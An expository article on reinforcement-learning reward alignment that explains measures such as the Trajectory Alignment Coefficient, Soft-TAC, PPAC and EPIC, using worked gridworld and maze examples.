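# Does a better-aligned reward function produce a better reinforcement-learning policy?

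## What do reward alignment and policy performance mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to play Go and poker, cool data centres and fine-tune language models.

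Someone has to supply the reward function, the rule that produces those numbers. For a board game, the designers can reward a win. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that most tasks outside games have no equivalent of a win. When the job is answering emails or running a business, the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants it done. Designers therefore train the agent on a reward function that approximates those intentions, with varying accuracy.

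Reward alignment is the degree to which the reward function ranks behaviour as the intended objective does. Policy performance is how well the trained agent serves that objective. Better alignment may not bring the expected improvement in performance, because the reward function affects the policy through training, and that link can fail at more than one point.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

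The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition rule, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state; it is the thing that training changes. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, one recorded run of states and actions. The return of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

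G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, while with γ at 0.5, a reward only ten steps away counts for about 0.1%. Because chance usually plays a part, one policy can produce many trajectories. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average of the trajectories' returns weighted by their probabilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

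An agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so a reward that looks sensible at each step can still encourage the wrong behaviour. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a grid with a goal cell, no discounting, and a designer who wants the agent to arrive as quickly as possible. With a reward of −1 for every step until the goal, the return is minus the travel time, so the agent maximises it by taking the shortest route. With a reward of +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, the agent can increase its return without limit by repeatedly stepping away and back, never arriving.

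A reward function and a discount factor together rank all trajectories by return and all policies by expected return. Knox stresses that these rankings do not depend on whether or how an agent is trained. Alignment concerns how well they match the rankings the designers have in mind.

Regret measures how much less true return a policy earns than the best available policy. Computing it requires a true reward, which is a reward function that encodes the intended objective exactly. Researchers have a true reward only in test settings they built themselves.

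### Hungry-Thirsty

One such test setting, Hungry-Thirsty, serves as the running example. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced it in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* as a 6 by 6 grid in which an agent lives one long life without episodes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, divided that life into episodes of 200 steps and added a 4 by 4 grid, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) also used in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. The 4 by 4 version has these rules.

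Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves between cells. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty. A successful meal removes hunger for only one step. At each step the agent has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The state consists of the agent's position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty.

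The task metric, which designers use to judge a finished policy, is the number of steps in an episode that the agent spends without hunger. Drinking doesn't count towards this metric, but no agent can do well without it. The best behaviour is to go to the water and drink when thirsty, then go to the food and eat until thirst returns, which happens ten steps after drinking on average. The food is 3 to 9 steps from the water, depending on which corners they occupy. At 9 steps, an agent that has just drunk reaches the food before getting thirsty again only about four times in ten. Even the optimal policy therefore leaves the agent hungry much of the time. For one layout with food and water in neighbouring corners, Muslimani and colleagues calculated that this policy averages about 96 steps without hunger out of 200.

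Every reward function in this world is a list of four weights, [a, b, c, d]. Booth and colleagues fix the order as follows:

| Weight | The agent is |
|---|---|
| a | hungry and thirsty |
| b | hungry, not thirsty |
| c | not hungry, thirsty |
| d | neither hungry nor thirsty |

The weights [0, 0, 1, 1] pay one point for each step without hunger and nothing else. That is the task metric rewritten as a reward, and so the true reward of Hungry-Thirsty. (Booth and colleagues note that such a translation does not exist for every task metric, since a reward depends on single steps and some objectives depend on the whole history.)

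The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is also sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere an untrained agent is likely to go. Until the agent happens to drink, cross the grid and eat before thirst returns, every step gives zero reward and no hint of what to try next. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps. One that Singh and colleagues examined is [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], under which a hungry agent loses a little less at each step once it has quenched its thirst, so drinking improves its reward before it has ever eaten. Designers use dense rewards because they ease credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome. Density and alignment are separate properties. For example, the weights [0, 1, 0, 1] give frequent feedback by adding a point for every step without thirst, but they are badly aligned.

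### Four things that are easy to confuse

The intended objective is what the designers want. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a theoretical paper from 2022, formalises it as a preference relation that specifies, for any two probability distributions over histories of what the designer observes, which one the designer likes at least as much as the other. The paper then treats a reward function as an attempt to express that relation in numbers. Singh and colleagues make the same distinction in evolutionary terms, between the designer's "fitness function" and the agent's reward function. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, distinguish the designer's goals from the agent's goals.

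The candidate reward is the reward function being evaluated, and the agent trains on it. Engineers may write it by hand, as with the four weights in Hungry-Thirsty, or learn it from data. A learned reward function is called a reward model and is usually a neural network. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) analyses the common procedure in which people compare pairs of trajectory segments and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices.

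The optimal policy under the candidate reward, or the set of equally good ones, depends only on that reward, the discount factor and the environment, not on the learning algorithm. A computer can calculate it directly in a world with 16 cells and two yes-or-no variables, but this isn't possible in most environments of practical interest.

The learned policy is what a particular algorithm, with particular settings, reaches in a particular training run. A different learning rate or random seed may produce a different policy from the same reward. The discount factor is formally part of the problem, but Booth and colleagues observe that people typically choose it with the learning algorithm in mind. This choice can change alignment itself. Suppose the true weights are [0, 0, 1, 1], and one trajectory has a single hunger-free step, at t = 1, while another has 21, from t = 10 to t = 30. The second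 trajectory scores 21 times as high on the task metric, and its return is about 17 times as high when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0.5, the first trajectory's return is 0.5 and the second's is about 0.002, so the order flips. For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues define alignment for a reward and a discount factor as a pair.

### Two links, and how each can break

A candidate reward can influence the final result only through two steps. The reward determines an optimal policy, and training then may or may not bring the learned policy closer to that optimum. Leike and colleagues describe the same division as learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it, and they distinguish the reward model's alignment from the policy's.

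A policy can be optimal under the candidate reward and still be bad by the designers' standard. Suppose someone designing a reward for Hungry-Thirsty reasons that thirst prevents eating, and picks [0, 1, 0, 1]. The optimal policy is to walk to the water and drink for the rest of the episode. The agent never eats, so its task metric is zero. A better algorithm or longer training would not fix this, because the agent would only reach the water sooner.

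An agent does not learn the optimal policy when training falls short. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is faultless, yet an agent that explores too little may never eat during training and may end up with a policy no better than wandering. This is an example of what Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap, the difference between the reward an agent was given and the reward it seems, from its behaviour, to be pursuing.

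Where a true reward exists, the two links correspond to two terms of the regret. Write G for expected true return, π\* for the best policy under the true reward, π\*c for the optimal policy under the candidate reward, and π for the learned policy. Then

G(π\*) − G(π) = [G(π\*) − G(π\*c)] + [G(π\*c) − G(π)].

The first bracket is the loss due to the reward and cannot be negative. The second is the difference due to training and can have either sign, so poor training can partly hide a poor reward. For example, an agent that has learned [0, 1, 0, 1] badly may occasionally wander to the food and eat, and it will then score higher on the task metric than an agent that learned the same reward perfectly.

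An alignment score is computed from the reward without reference to any learning algorithm, so it bears most directly on the first bracket. It might also carry some information about the second. An agent in training spends much of its time on mediocre trajectories, and a reward that ranks those correctly could plausibly guide it better than one that is right only about the best. For roughly this reason, Muslimani and colleagues chose to measure agreement over the whole ranking, including between rewards that share an optimal policy. Booth and colleagues apply a narrower test, in which a reward "encodes the task" if its optimal policy matches the optimal policy under the true reward. A reward can pass that test and still rank everything below the best incorrectly.

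Policy performance can also be measured in different ways. Booth and colleagues add up the task metric over all training episodes, so a reward that speeds up learning scores well even if every agent reaches the same final performance. Muslimani and colleagues report the final return and the area under the learning curve separately. Singh and colleagues define an optimal reward function without reference to alignment, as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness across the environments of interest. That function may or may not resemble the designer's objective.

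### Why designers want a score

The obvious way to judge a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. Most reward design works this way. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes trial and error as common among experts.

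Each trial of a reward function requires training an agent. Even in the small 6 by 6 version of Hungry-Thirsty, Booth and colleagues needed between 3 and 11 minutes to train one agent with a neural network, and they had 5,196 sets of reward weights to compare. Training ten agents for each set, at three minutes per agent, would have taken more than 100 days of machine time for a single algorithm.

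A faster computer would shorten training, but it would not show why a trained agent behaves badly. The designer still cannot tell whether the reward was wrong or the training failed, and may throw away a sound reward. Gleave and colleagues call this a false negative. Repeated trials with one algorithm can also lead to reward overfitting, in which the designer tunes the reward to that algorithm's quirks.

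False positives are harder to notice. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, where the user prefers A to B and B to C. The agent's reward ranks A first, C second and B last. In testing, the agent goes to A, so the reward appears correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user wanted least. Watching the agent in testing could not have revealed the error, because its behaviour there depended only on which state the reward ranked first.

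Comparing the rankings directly would have revealed it without a training run, which is why measures such as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) of Muslimani and colleagues are appealing. TAC is a rank correlation between an expert's preferences over trajectories and those that a candidate reward implies. Computing it requires a set of trajectories and an expert to rank them.

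## How is alignment measured from rankings of behaviour?

Muslimani and colleagues compute the TAC in four steps.

1. An expert compares pairs of trajectories and says, for each pair, which one is better or that the two are equally good.
2. The candidate reward and its discount factor give every trajectory a return. In each pair, the reward ranks the trajectory with the higher return first.
3. Each pair goes into a group. P counts the concordant pairs, which the expert and the reward put in the same order. Q counts the discordant pairs, which they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ counts the pairs that tie only for the expert.
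4. The four counts go into Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that dates from 1945:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

The result is 1 if the reward orders every pair as the expert does, −1 if it orders every pair the opposite way, and 0 if concordant and discordant pairs are equally common. The first bracket under the root is the number of pairs in which the expert ranks one behaviour above the other, and the second is the same count for the reward. A pair tied in both rankings does not affect the result.

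The expert does not need to compare every pair. If the expert says only that A and B are each better than C, the calculation uses those two pairs and skips A against B. The calculation assumes that an expert who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Too few comparisons make the score unreliable, as *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found when it used the TAC to filter rewards for a racing game.

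Rank correlation is a good way to measure alignment because people can usually say which of two trajectories is better, but not by how much. Pearson correlation, the most familiar measure, needs numbers on both sides and is sensitive to outliers. In a study of how to score automatic measures of translation quality, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (*Ties Matter*, 2023) added one extreme point to a noisy set of scores and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Kendall rank correlation of 0.82. A single trajectory with a huge negative return could distort a Pearson correlation in the same way.

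Ranking whole trajectories also reveals errors that a step-by-step comparison would miss. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for tasks with several objectives, notes that a learned reward can correlate well with the true reward state by state and still rank whole behaviours in the wrong order.

### A driving example

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a car that can drive safely (a return of 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). They add a fourth item, a gamble in which the car drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

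| Place | Candidate reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe driving (10) | safe driving |
| 2 | gamble (4) | parked |
| 3 | parked (0) | gamble |
| 4 | crash (−50) | crash |

Four items make six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the expert's on five of them and differs on whether the gamble is better than staying parked. There are no ties, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Without the gamble, the TAC would be 1, because the expert and the reward rank all three pairs of single trajectories the same way. Adding the gamble shows that the crash penalty is too small. Under this reward, driving is worth more than parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. The penalty would have to exceed 90 for the gamble to rank below parking and the TAC to rise to 1.

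This is why Muslimani and colleagues define the TAC for probability distributions over trajectories, with a single trajectory as a special case. Distributions are harder to show to an expert than video clips, though. In their study of Hungry-Thirsty, the researchers ranked 12 single trajectories. Ranking single trajectories can fail to reveal that a reward function treats risk wrongly.

### Pairwise accuracy and ties

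Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs that a reward ranks as the labeller did. Without ties, this share is A = P/(P + Q), the share of wrongly ranked pairs is 1 − A, and the denominator of the TAC shrinks to P + Q. Therefore

TAC = (P − Q)/(P + Q) = A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1.

The driving reward has a pairwise accuracy of 5/6, or about 0.83. Doubling 5/6 and subtracting one gives 0.67 again. A reward that ranked pairs at random would have an accuracy of about 0.5 and a TAC of about 0. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, point out the same equivalence between pairwise accuracy and Kendall's coefficient in machine translation research.

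The identity lets us compare scores from two fields that rarely use each other's terms. Researchers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) score a reward model mainly by pairwise accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), for example, counts how often a reward model picks the answer a human rater preferred, excluding comparisons the rater called a tie. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) considers several possible scores, including accuracy and Kendall's coefficient. Under the identity, a language-model reward with 80% accuracy and a control reward with a TAC of 0.6 have done equally well on their respective pairs.

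In a control task, the expert ranks a small set of trajectories against each other, so one trajectory usually appears in many comparisons. In language-model data, both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the pairs are spread over a large number of prompts.

The identity fails when there are ties, which are common under sparse rewards. For example, suppose an expert strictly ranks five Hungry-Thirsty trajectories, in two of which the agent never eats. Under the true reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], both of those have a return of zero, but the expert prefers the one in which the agent found the water to the one in which it only wandered. If the reward agrees with the expert on the other nine pairs, then P = 9, X₀ = 1 and the TAC is 9/√(10 × 9), or about 0.95. Pairwise accuracy would be 100% if the researcher dropped the tied pair and 90% if the researcher counted it as a mistake. If the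 expert instead ranked by the task metric alone, the pair would be tied in both rankings and excluded, and the TAC would be 1.

Deutsch and colleagues show that tau-b can treat ties badly. In one of their examples, human raters gave six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic measure reproduced the four-way tie and swapped only the top two translations, so it got one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another predicted no ties, so it missed all six tied pairs. Tau-b gave the two measures almost the same score, 0.78 and 0.77, because it gives no credit for a correctly predicted tie. Pairwise accuracy that also credits correctly predicted ties gave them 0.93 and 0.60.

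Tau-b is undefined when one of the two rankings ties every trajectory, because the formula then divides zero by zero. For example, a reward that gives the same amount at every step has no TAC when all trajectories are equally long, because they all have the same return.

### Rescaling and shaping

Different reward functions can be equivalent for alignment. Doubling every reward doubles every return but changes no ranking, so an alignment score that changed as a result would mislead the designer. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two common changes to the reward function leave the TAC the same.

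The first change is positive linear rescaling, which turns a reward r into αr + β, where α is positive. If trajectories go on forever, a trajectory's return becomes

G′ = αG + β(1 + γ + γ² + …) = αG + β/(1 − γ).

Every return is multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same amount, so the order of the trajectories can't change, and neither can the TAC.

The theorem assumes an infinite horizon. This matters for the added constant β, because if episodes can end at different times, a longer trajectory collects β more often. In the grid example from Knox's slides, a reward of −1 per step makes the shortest route the best. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, so the longest route becomes the best and the ranking reverses. This problem doesn't arise when all episodes have the same length, as in Hungry-Thirsty. Multiplying by α preserves the ranking in either case.

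The second change is potential-based shaping, which designers use to speed up learning. They choose a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, such as a higher number for states nearer the goal. They then add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state).

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms nearly all cancel. Discounted and written out one step at a time, they are

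[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next one. Over an infinite trajectory with a bounded potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains, so G′ = G − Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore subtracts the starting state's potential from each return, regardless of what happens afterwards.

If two trajectories begin in the same state, shaping subtracts the same amount from both returns, so their order stays the same. This also holds for two distributions over trajectories with the same distribution of start states, since both lose the average of Φ over those states. If the start states differ, the order can change. Suppose one trajectory has a return of 10 and starts where the potential is 7, while another has a return of 4 and starts where the potential is 0. Shaping changes their returns to 3 and 4, which reverses their order. Muslimani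 and colleagues prove that a potential with this effect exists whenever the start-state distributions differ. Shaping is therefore guaranteed to leave the TAC unchanged only if both sides of each comparison have the same start-state distribution. For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues fixed the agent's start cell and the positions of food and water when they collected trajectories.

In a finite episode of T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so it also depends on the final state. In Hungry-Thirsty, with γ at 0.99 and episodes of 200 steps, γᵀ is about 0.13, so the return includes about 13% of the final state's potential. That could reverse the order of two trajectories with similar returns. The final-state term is zero if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end.

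Invariance to shaping limits how well TAC can predict the learned policy. When these conditions hold, a sparse reward and a well-shaped version of it have the same TAC, although an agent may learn much faster from the shaped one.

### Soft-TAC

The TAC can also serve as a target for learning a reward model, but not directly. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes their weights slightly in the direction that reduces a loss. A change that small usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the TAC stays the same and gradient descent has no direction to follow. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced a smooth approximation, Soft-TAC. Zheng, Zhang and Huang had used a similar one in 2023 to classify images.

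For each pair of trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, let y be 1 if the person prefers τ₁ and −1 if the person prefers τ₂. Soft-TAC is the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(k · [G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)]),

and the training loss is 1 minus this average. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 for large negative inputs, through 0, to 1 for large positive ones. A pair that the reward ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore adds nearly 1, a pair that it ranks wrongly by a wide margin adds nearly −1, and a close call adds something near 0. As the constant k grows, tanh approaches a step, and Soft-TAC approaches the TAC. The proof assumes that no pairs tie.

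Unlike the TAC, Soft-TAC depends on the scale of the reward. With k = 1, the value used in the experiments, the driving example has a Soft-TAC of 0.67, because all its returns are far apart. If the designer divides every reward by 100, the TAC stays at 0.67, but Soft-TAC falls to about 0.27.

The usual loss for learning from preferences is cross-entropy, which penalises a wrongly ranked pair more heavily the further apart its returns are, so one mislabelled pair can strongly counteract all the correct ones. Soft-TAC uses tanh, which flattens out at both ends, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin has almost no influence. In a toy example in the paper, a model with a single weight learned from five comparisons, one of them mislabelled. Under cross-entropy, the gradient from the mislabelled pair stayed around 1.5, several times as large as those from the correct pairs, and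 the weight barely grew. Under Soft-TAC, that gradient fell to about 0.0006, against about 0.035 for the correct pairs, and the weight rose steadily.

The drawback of this tolerance is that when the label is right and the model is badly wrong, training barely corrects the error, because tanh is nearly flat there.

The paper proves two results about Soft-TAC. If the labels contain no errors and the model can represent some reward that fits them all, the rewards that minimise the loss are exactly those that match every preference. Random labelling errors don't change the best solution, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. Both results hold in the limit as k grows without bound, where the loss becomes a step function and gradient descent no longer works. They don't show what training at k = 1 will find, which has to be tested through experiments in control tasks.

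### Ranking a chain of policies

Wang, Ou and colleagues (*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, AAAI 2026) object that pairwise scores miss fine distinctions. An excellent reward and a mediocre one can both have a TAC of 1 if both rank the better trajectory first in every pair. Their alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), adds a chain of intermediate policies between the rejected and preferred behaviour and measures how well the candidate reward ranks the whole chain. Like the TAC, it can be computed without the true reward.

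The data are pairs of trajectories that begin in the same state, one preferred and one rejected. An imitation-learning algorithm uses the preferred trajectories to estimate the value of each action in each state, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. Another algorithm trains a policy to copy the rejected trajectories, and this policy is the bottom of the chain.

The algorithm makes each later policy by revising the one before. It multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's advantage, which is the amount by which its estimated value exceeds the current policy's average in that state. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Wang and colleagues prove that with exact estimates, every revision raises the true expected return from every state until the policy matches the expert's. The algorithm therefore builds the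 policies in order from worst to best, so nobody has to rank them.

To score a candidate reward, Wang and colleagues pick K policies from the chain, spaced roughly evenly in estimated value. They run each policy several times from the start state of each pair and rank the policies by their average return under the candidate reward. They then compare this ranking with the order of the chain using Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson correlation applied to ranks:

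ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. PPAC is the average of ρ over all the start states. Like the TAC, it ignores positive linear rescaling and potential-based shaping. The two scales are not interchangeable, however: Spearman's correlation for the driving example is 0.8, against a TAC of 0.67.

PPAC also takes more work than the TAC, which needs only recorded trajectories and an expert's comparisons. PPAC needs an environment to run new policies in, and building the chain takes some training, although the same chain can be used for any number of candidate rewards.

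Wang and colleagues tested both scores on two tasks. In DoorKey, a gridworld, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. In HalfCheetah, a continuous-control task, it must make a simulated two-legged body run forward. The preferred trajectories came from a fully trained agent and the rejected ones from an earlier stage of the same kind of training. For each of ten DoorKey layouts, they used five trajectories of each kind and K = 5. For HalfCheetah, they used 50 of each kind and K = 20. They built five candidate rewards of descending quality.

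| Candidate reward | TAC, DoorKey | PPAC, DoorKey | TAC, HalfCheetah | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

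PPAC separated the flawed rewards from the sound ones in both tasks, while the TAC gave the first four rewards the same perfect score. The TAC could not easily tell them apart because every pair compared a trajectory from the trained agent with one from the half-trained agent. A reward only had to rank good behaviour above mediocre behaviour, and even the reward with the large bonus did so. PPAC compared more policies, with five policies making ten pairs and twenty making 190. If a ranking's Spearman correlation is below 1, at least one pair is in the wrong order, so a TAC computed on the same chains would also have fallen below 1.

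PPAC's advantage therefore seems to come from the intermediate policies rather than from no longer comparing pairs. Two variants that kept Spearman's correlation but built the chain differently did worse. One made its intermediate policies by adding noise to a copy of the expert, and in DoorKey the true reward scored 0.83 while the reward with the small bonus scored 0.91. The other took its intermediate policies from successive stages of a different imitation algorithm, and in HalfCheetah the first three rewards scored 0.98 each and the fourth scored 0.95.

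Research on machine translation offers better support for the criticism that pairwise scores discard information. With 14 translation systems there are 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take only 92 values. Thompson and colleagues found that 21 automatic measures of translation quality had only 11 different accuracies on one such dataset. When they replaced the right-or-wrong score for each pair with a graded one that reflected statistical confidence, all 21 measures received different scores. Grading pairs therefore recovers some of the lost information without a chain of policies.

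The bottom row of the table is odd, since one might expect an uninformative reward to score about 0. In DoorKey, episode length probably explains it. Better policies reach the goal and end the episode sooner, so a positive constant reward gives them a lower total and ranks the chain backwards. For the random reward in HalfCheetah, part of the explanation may be that all 50 pairs compared the same two policies. A fixed random function that happened to score the weaker policy higher would get nearly every pair wrong, while another might get nearly every pair right. A score near −1 therefore doesn't prove that a reward opposes the designer's objective.

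PPAC also makes the strong assumption that every preferred trajectory comes from a single policy that is optimal under the unknown true reward, and that every rejected one comes from a single worse policy. Wang and colleagues consider this plausible because the preferred trajectories are the best available examples of what people want. In ordinary preference data, however, a preferred trajectory is only the better of two and may lose to another. They acknowledge that with little data, the estimates of the expert's values become unreliable and the guarantee that each policy improves on the last no longer holds. They also describe a high score as closer to a necessary condition for a good reward than a sufficient one, because it is evidence about the reward only in the region the trajectories cover. They tested PPAC by whether it recovered the order in which they had built the five rewards,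 not by the performance of policies trained on them.

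## How is a reward compared with a known true reward?

The TAC and PPAC work without a true reward. In a test setting, researchers have one, so they can compare the two reward functions directly, without an expert. The obvious method is to subtract one from the other on every transition (a state, an action and a next state) and average the absolute differences.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that subtracting one reward from another can overstate or understate how much they differ. Multiplying a reward by a million makes the difference enormous but doesn't change the ranking of policies. A reward that gives 0.001 for success and one that gives −0.001 are almost equal numerically, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

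Shaping causes the same problem. For example, an agent in a world with two cells, Start and Goal, can stay or move at each step, and γ is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends at Goal. A designer shapes it with a potential of 0 at Start and 20 at Goal.

| Step | True reward | Shaped copy | Difference | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
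| Start to Goal | 1 | 11 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Goal to Start | 0 | −20 | −20 | −0.5 |
| Goal to Goal | 1 | −9 | −10 | 0.5 |

The average size of the difference between the shaped copy and the true reward is 10, ten times the largest true reward, but the best policy is the same under both. Although the shaped copy seems to penalize the agent for staying at Goal, staying there forever has a return of −18, which is higher than the −20 from moving to Start and remaining there.

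### EPIC

The last column of the table comes from the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed. Its first step rewrites each reward in a canonical form that is the same for every shaped version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lowercase letters denote the transition being scored. The capitals are random states and actions drawn from distributions the researcher chooses, with S and S′ drawn independently, and E is the average over those draws. The formula subtracts the average reward for steps out of s and adds the discounted average for steps out of s′. The last term centres the result. Shaping lowers the reward for every step out of a state by that state's potential. This lowers the average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change.

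In the two-cell world, with both cells equally likely, steps out of Start pay 5.5 on average under the shaped copy, steps out of Goal pay −14.5, and all steps together pay −4.5. For the step from Goal to Goal, the canonical form is therefore

−9 + 0.5 × (−14.5) − (−14.5) − 0.5 × (−4.5) = 0.5.

Under the true reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the same step gives 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5.

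The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the distance, because Pearson correlation ignores scale. The two-cell rewards have an EPIC distance of 0. Without the canonical form, their correlation would be only 0.48 and their distance 0.51.

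When both rewards depend only on the state, the shaping terms drop out and EPIC reduces to the correlation between the raw rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this simplified form to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a description. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) evaluates predicted rewards the same way.

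A simpler alternative is to correlate the returns of whole trajectories, which is closer to the TAC. Gleave and colleagues tried this in PointMass, where an agent moves along a line towards the origin. The distance between a sparse reward and its shaped copy was 0.56, although the two are equivalent, because the agent started in different places and shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each return. The EPIC distance between the same two rewards was less than 0.001.

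EPIC's formula does not include the environment's transition rule, so the distance is meant to remain valid if the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a 3 by 3 grid, Path and Cliff, which share an optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour through a row with a penalty of 1 to keep away from a drop with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, whereas training an agent on the grid without slipping would have suggested that they were the same.

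### EPIC distance and trained policies

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts performance in PointMaze, where a point must travel round a wall to a goal. They learned rewards by four methods, using data generated from the true reward. One method fitted reward labels directly and one learned from preferences between trajectories. The other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. They also wrote a misleading reward by hand, Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a remote spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

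They measured each reward's distance from the true reward in the original maze. They then trained new policies on each reward, with nine random seeds, both in that maze and in one where the wall had moved. Returns are calculated with the true reward, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
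| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two closest to the true reward trained good policies and the two farthest from it trained bad ones. This held even in the second maze, where a policy trained in the first would run straight into the wall. The finer ordering did not hold there. The preference reward was twice as far from the true reward as the label reward but trained a better policy, and both trained better policies than the true reward did. Because the four rewards fall into two widely separated groups, they can support only a coarse claim. Gleave and colleagues also saved the learned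 rewards at intermediate stages of training and found that distance and regret moved closely together, but these extra points come from the same task.

The Mirage reward shows how the distance can fail. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches the remote spot, so with random coverage Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any learned reward did. An expert never goes near the spot, and with expert coverage Mirage's distance was 0.00005, as low as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. The problem showed up only when coverage came from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

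The AIRL rewards had a related flaw. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. The rewards were apparently sound only on the transitions that the first policies visited, and an untrained policy visits different ones.

A learned reward can also get worse with more training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that, in small grid tasks, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 timesteps.

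### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's canonical form averages over transitions between every pair of states, most of which can't happen. On a 10 by 10 grid, there are 10,000 pairs of start and end cells. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, count fewer than 400 possible transitions for an agent that moves one cell at a time.

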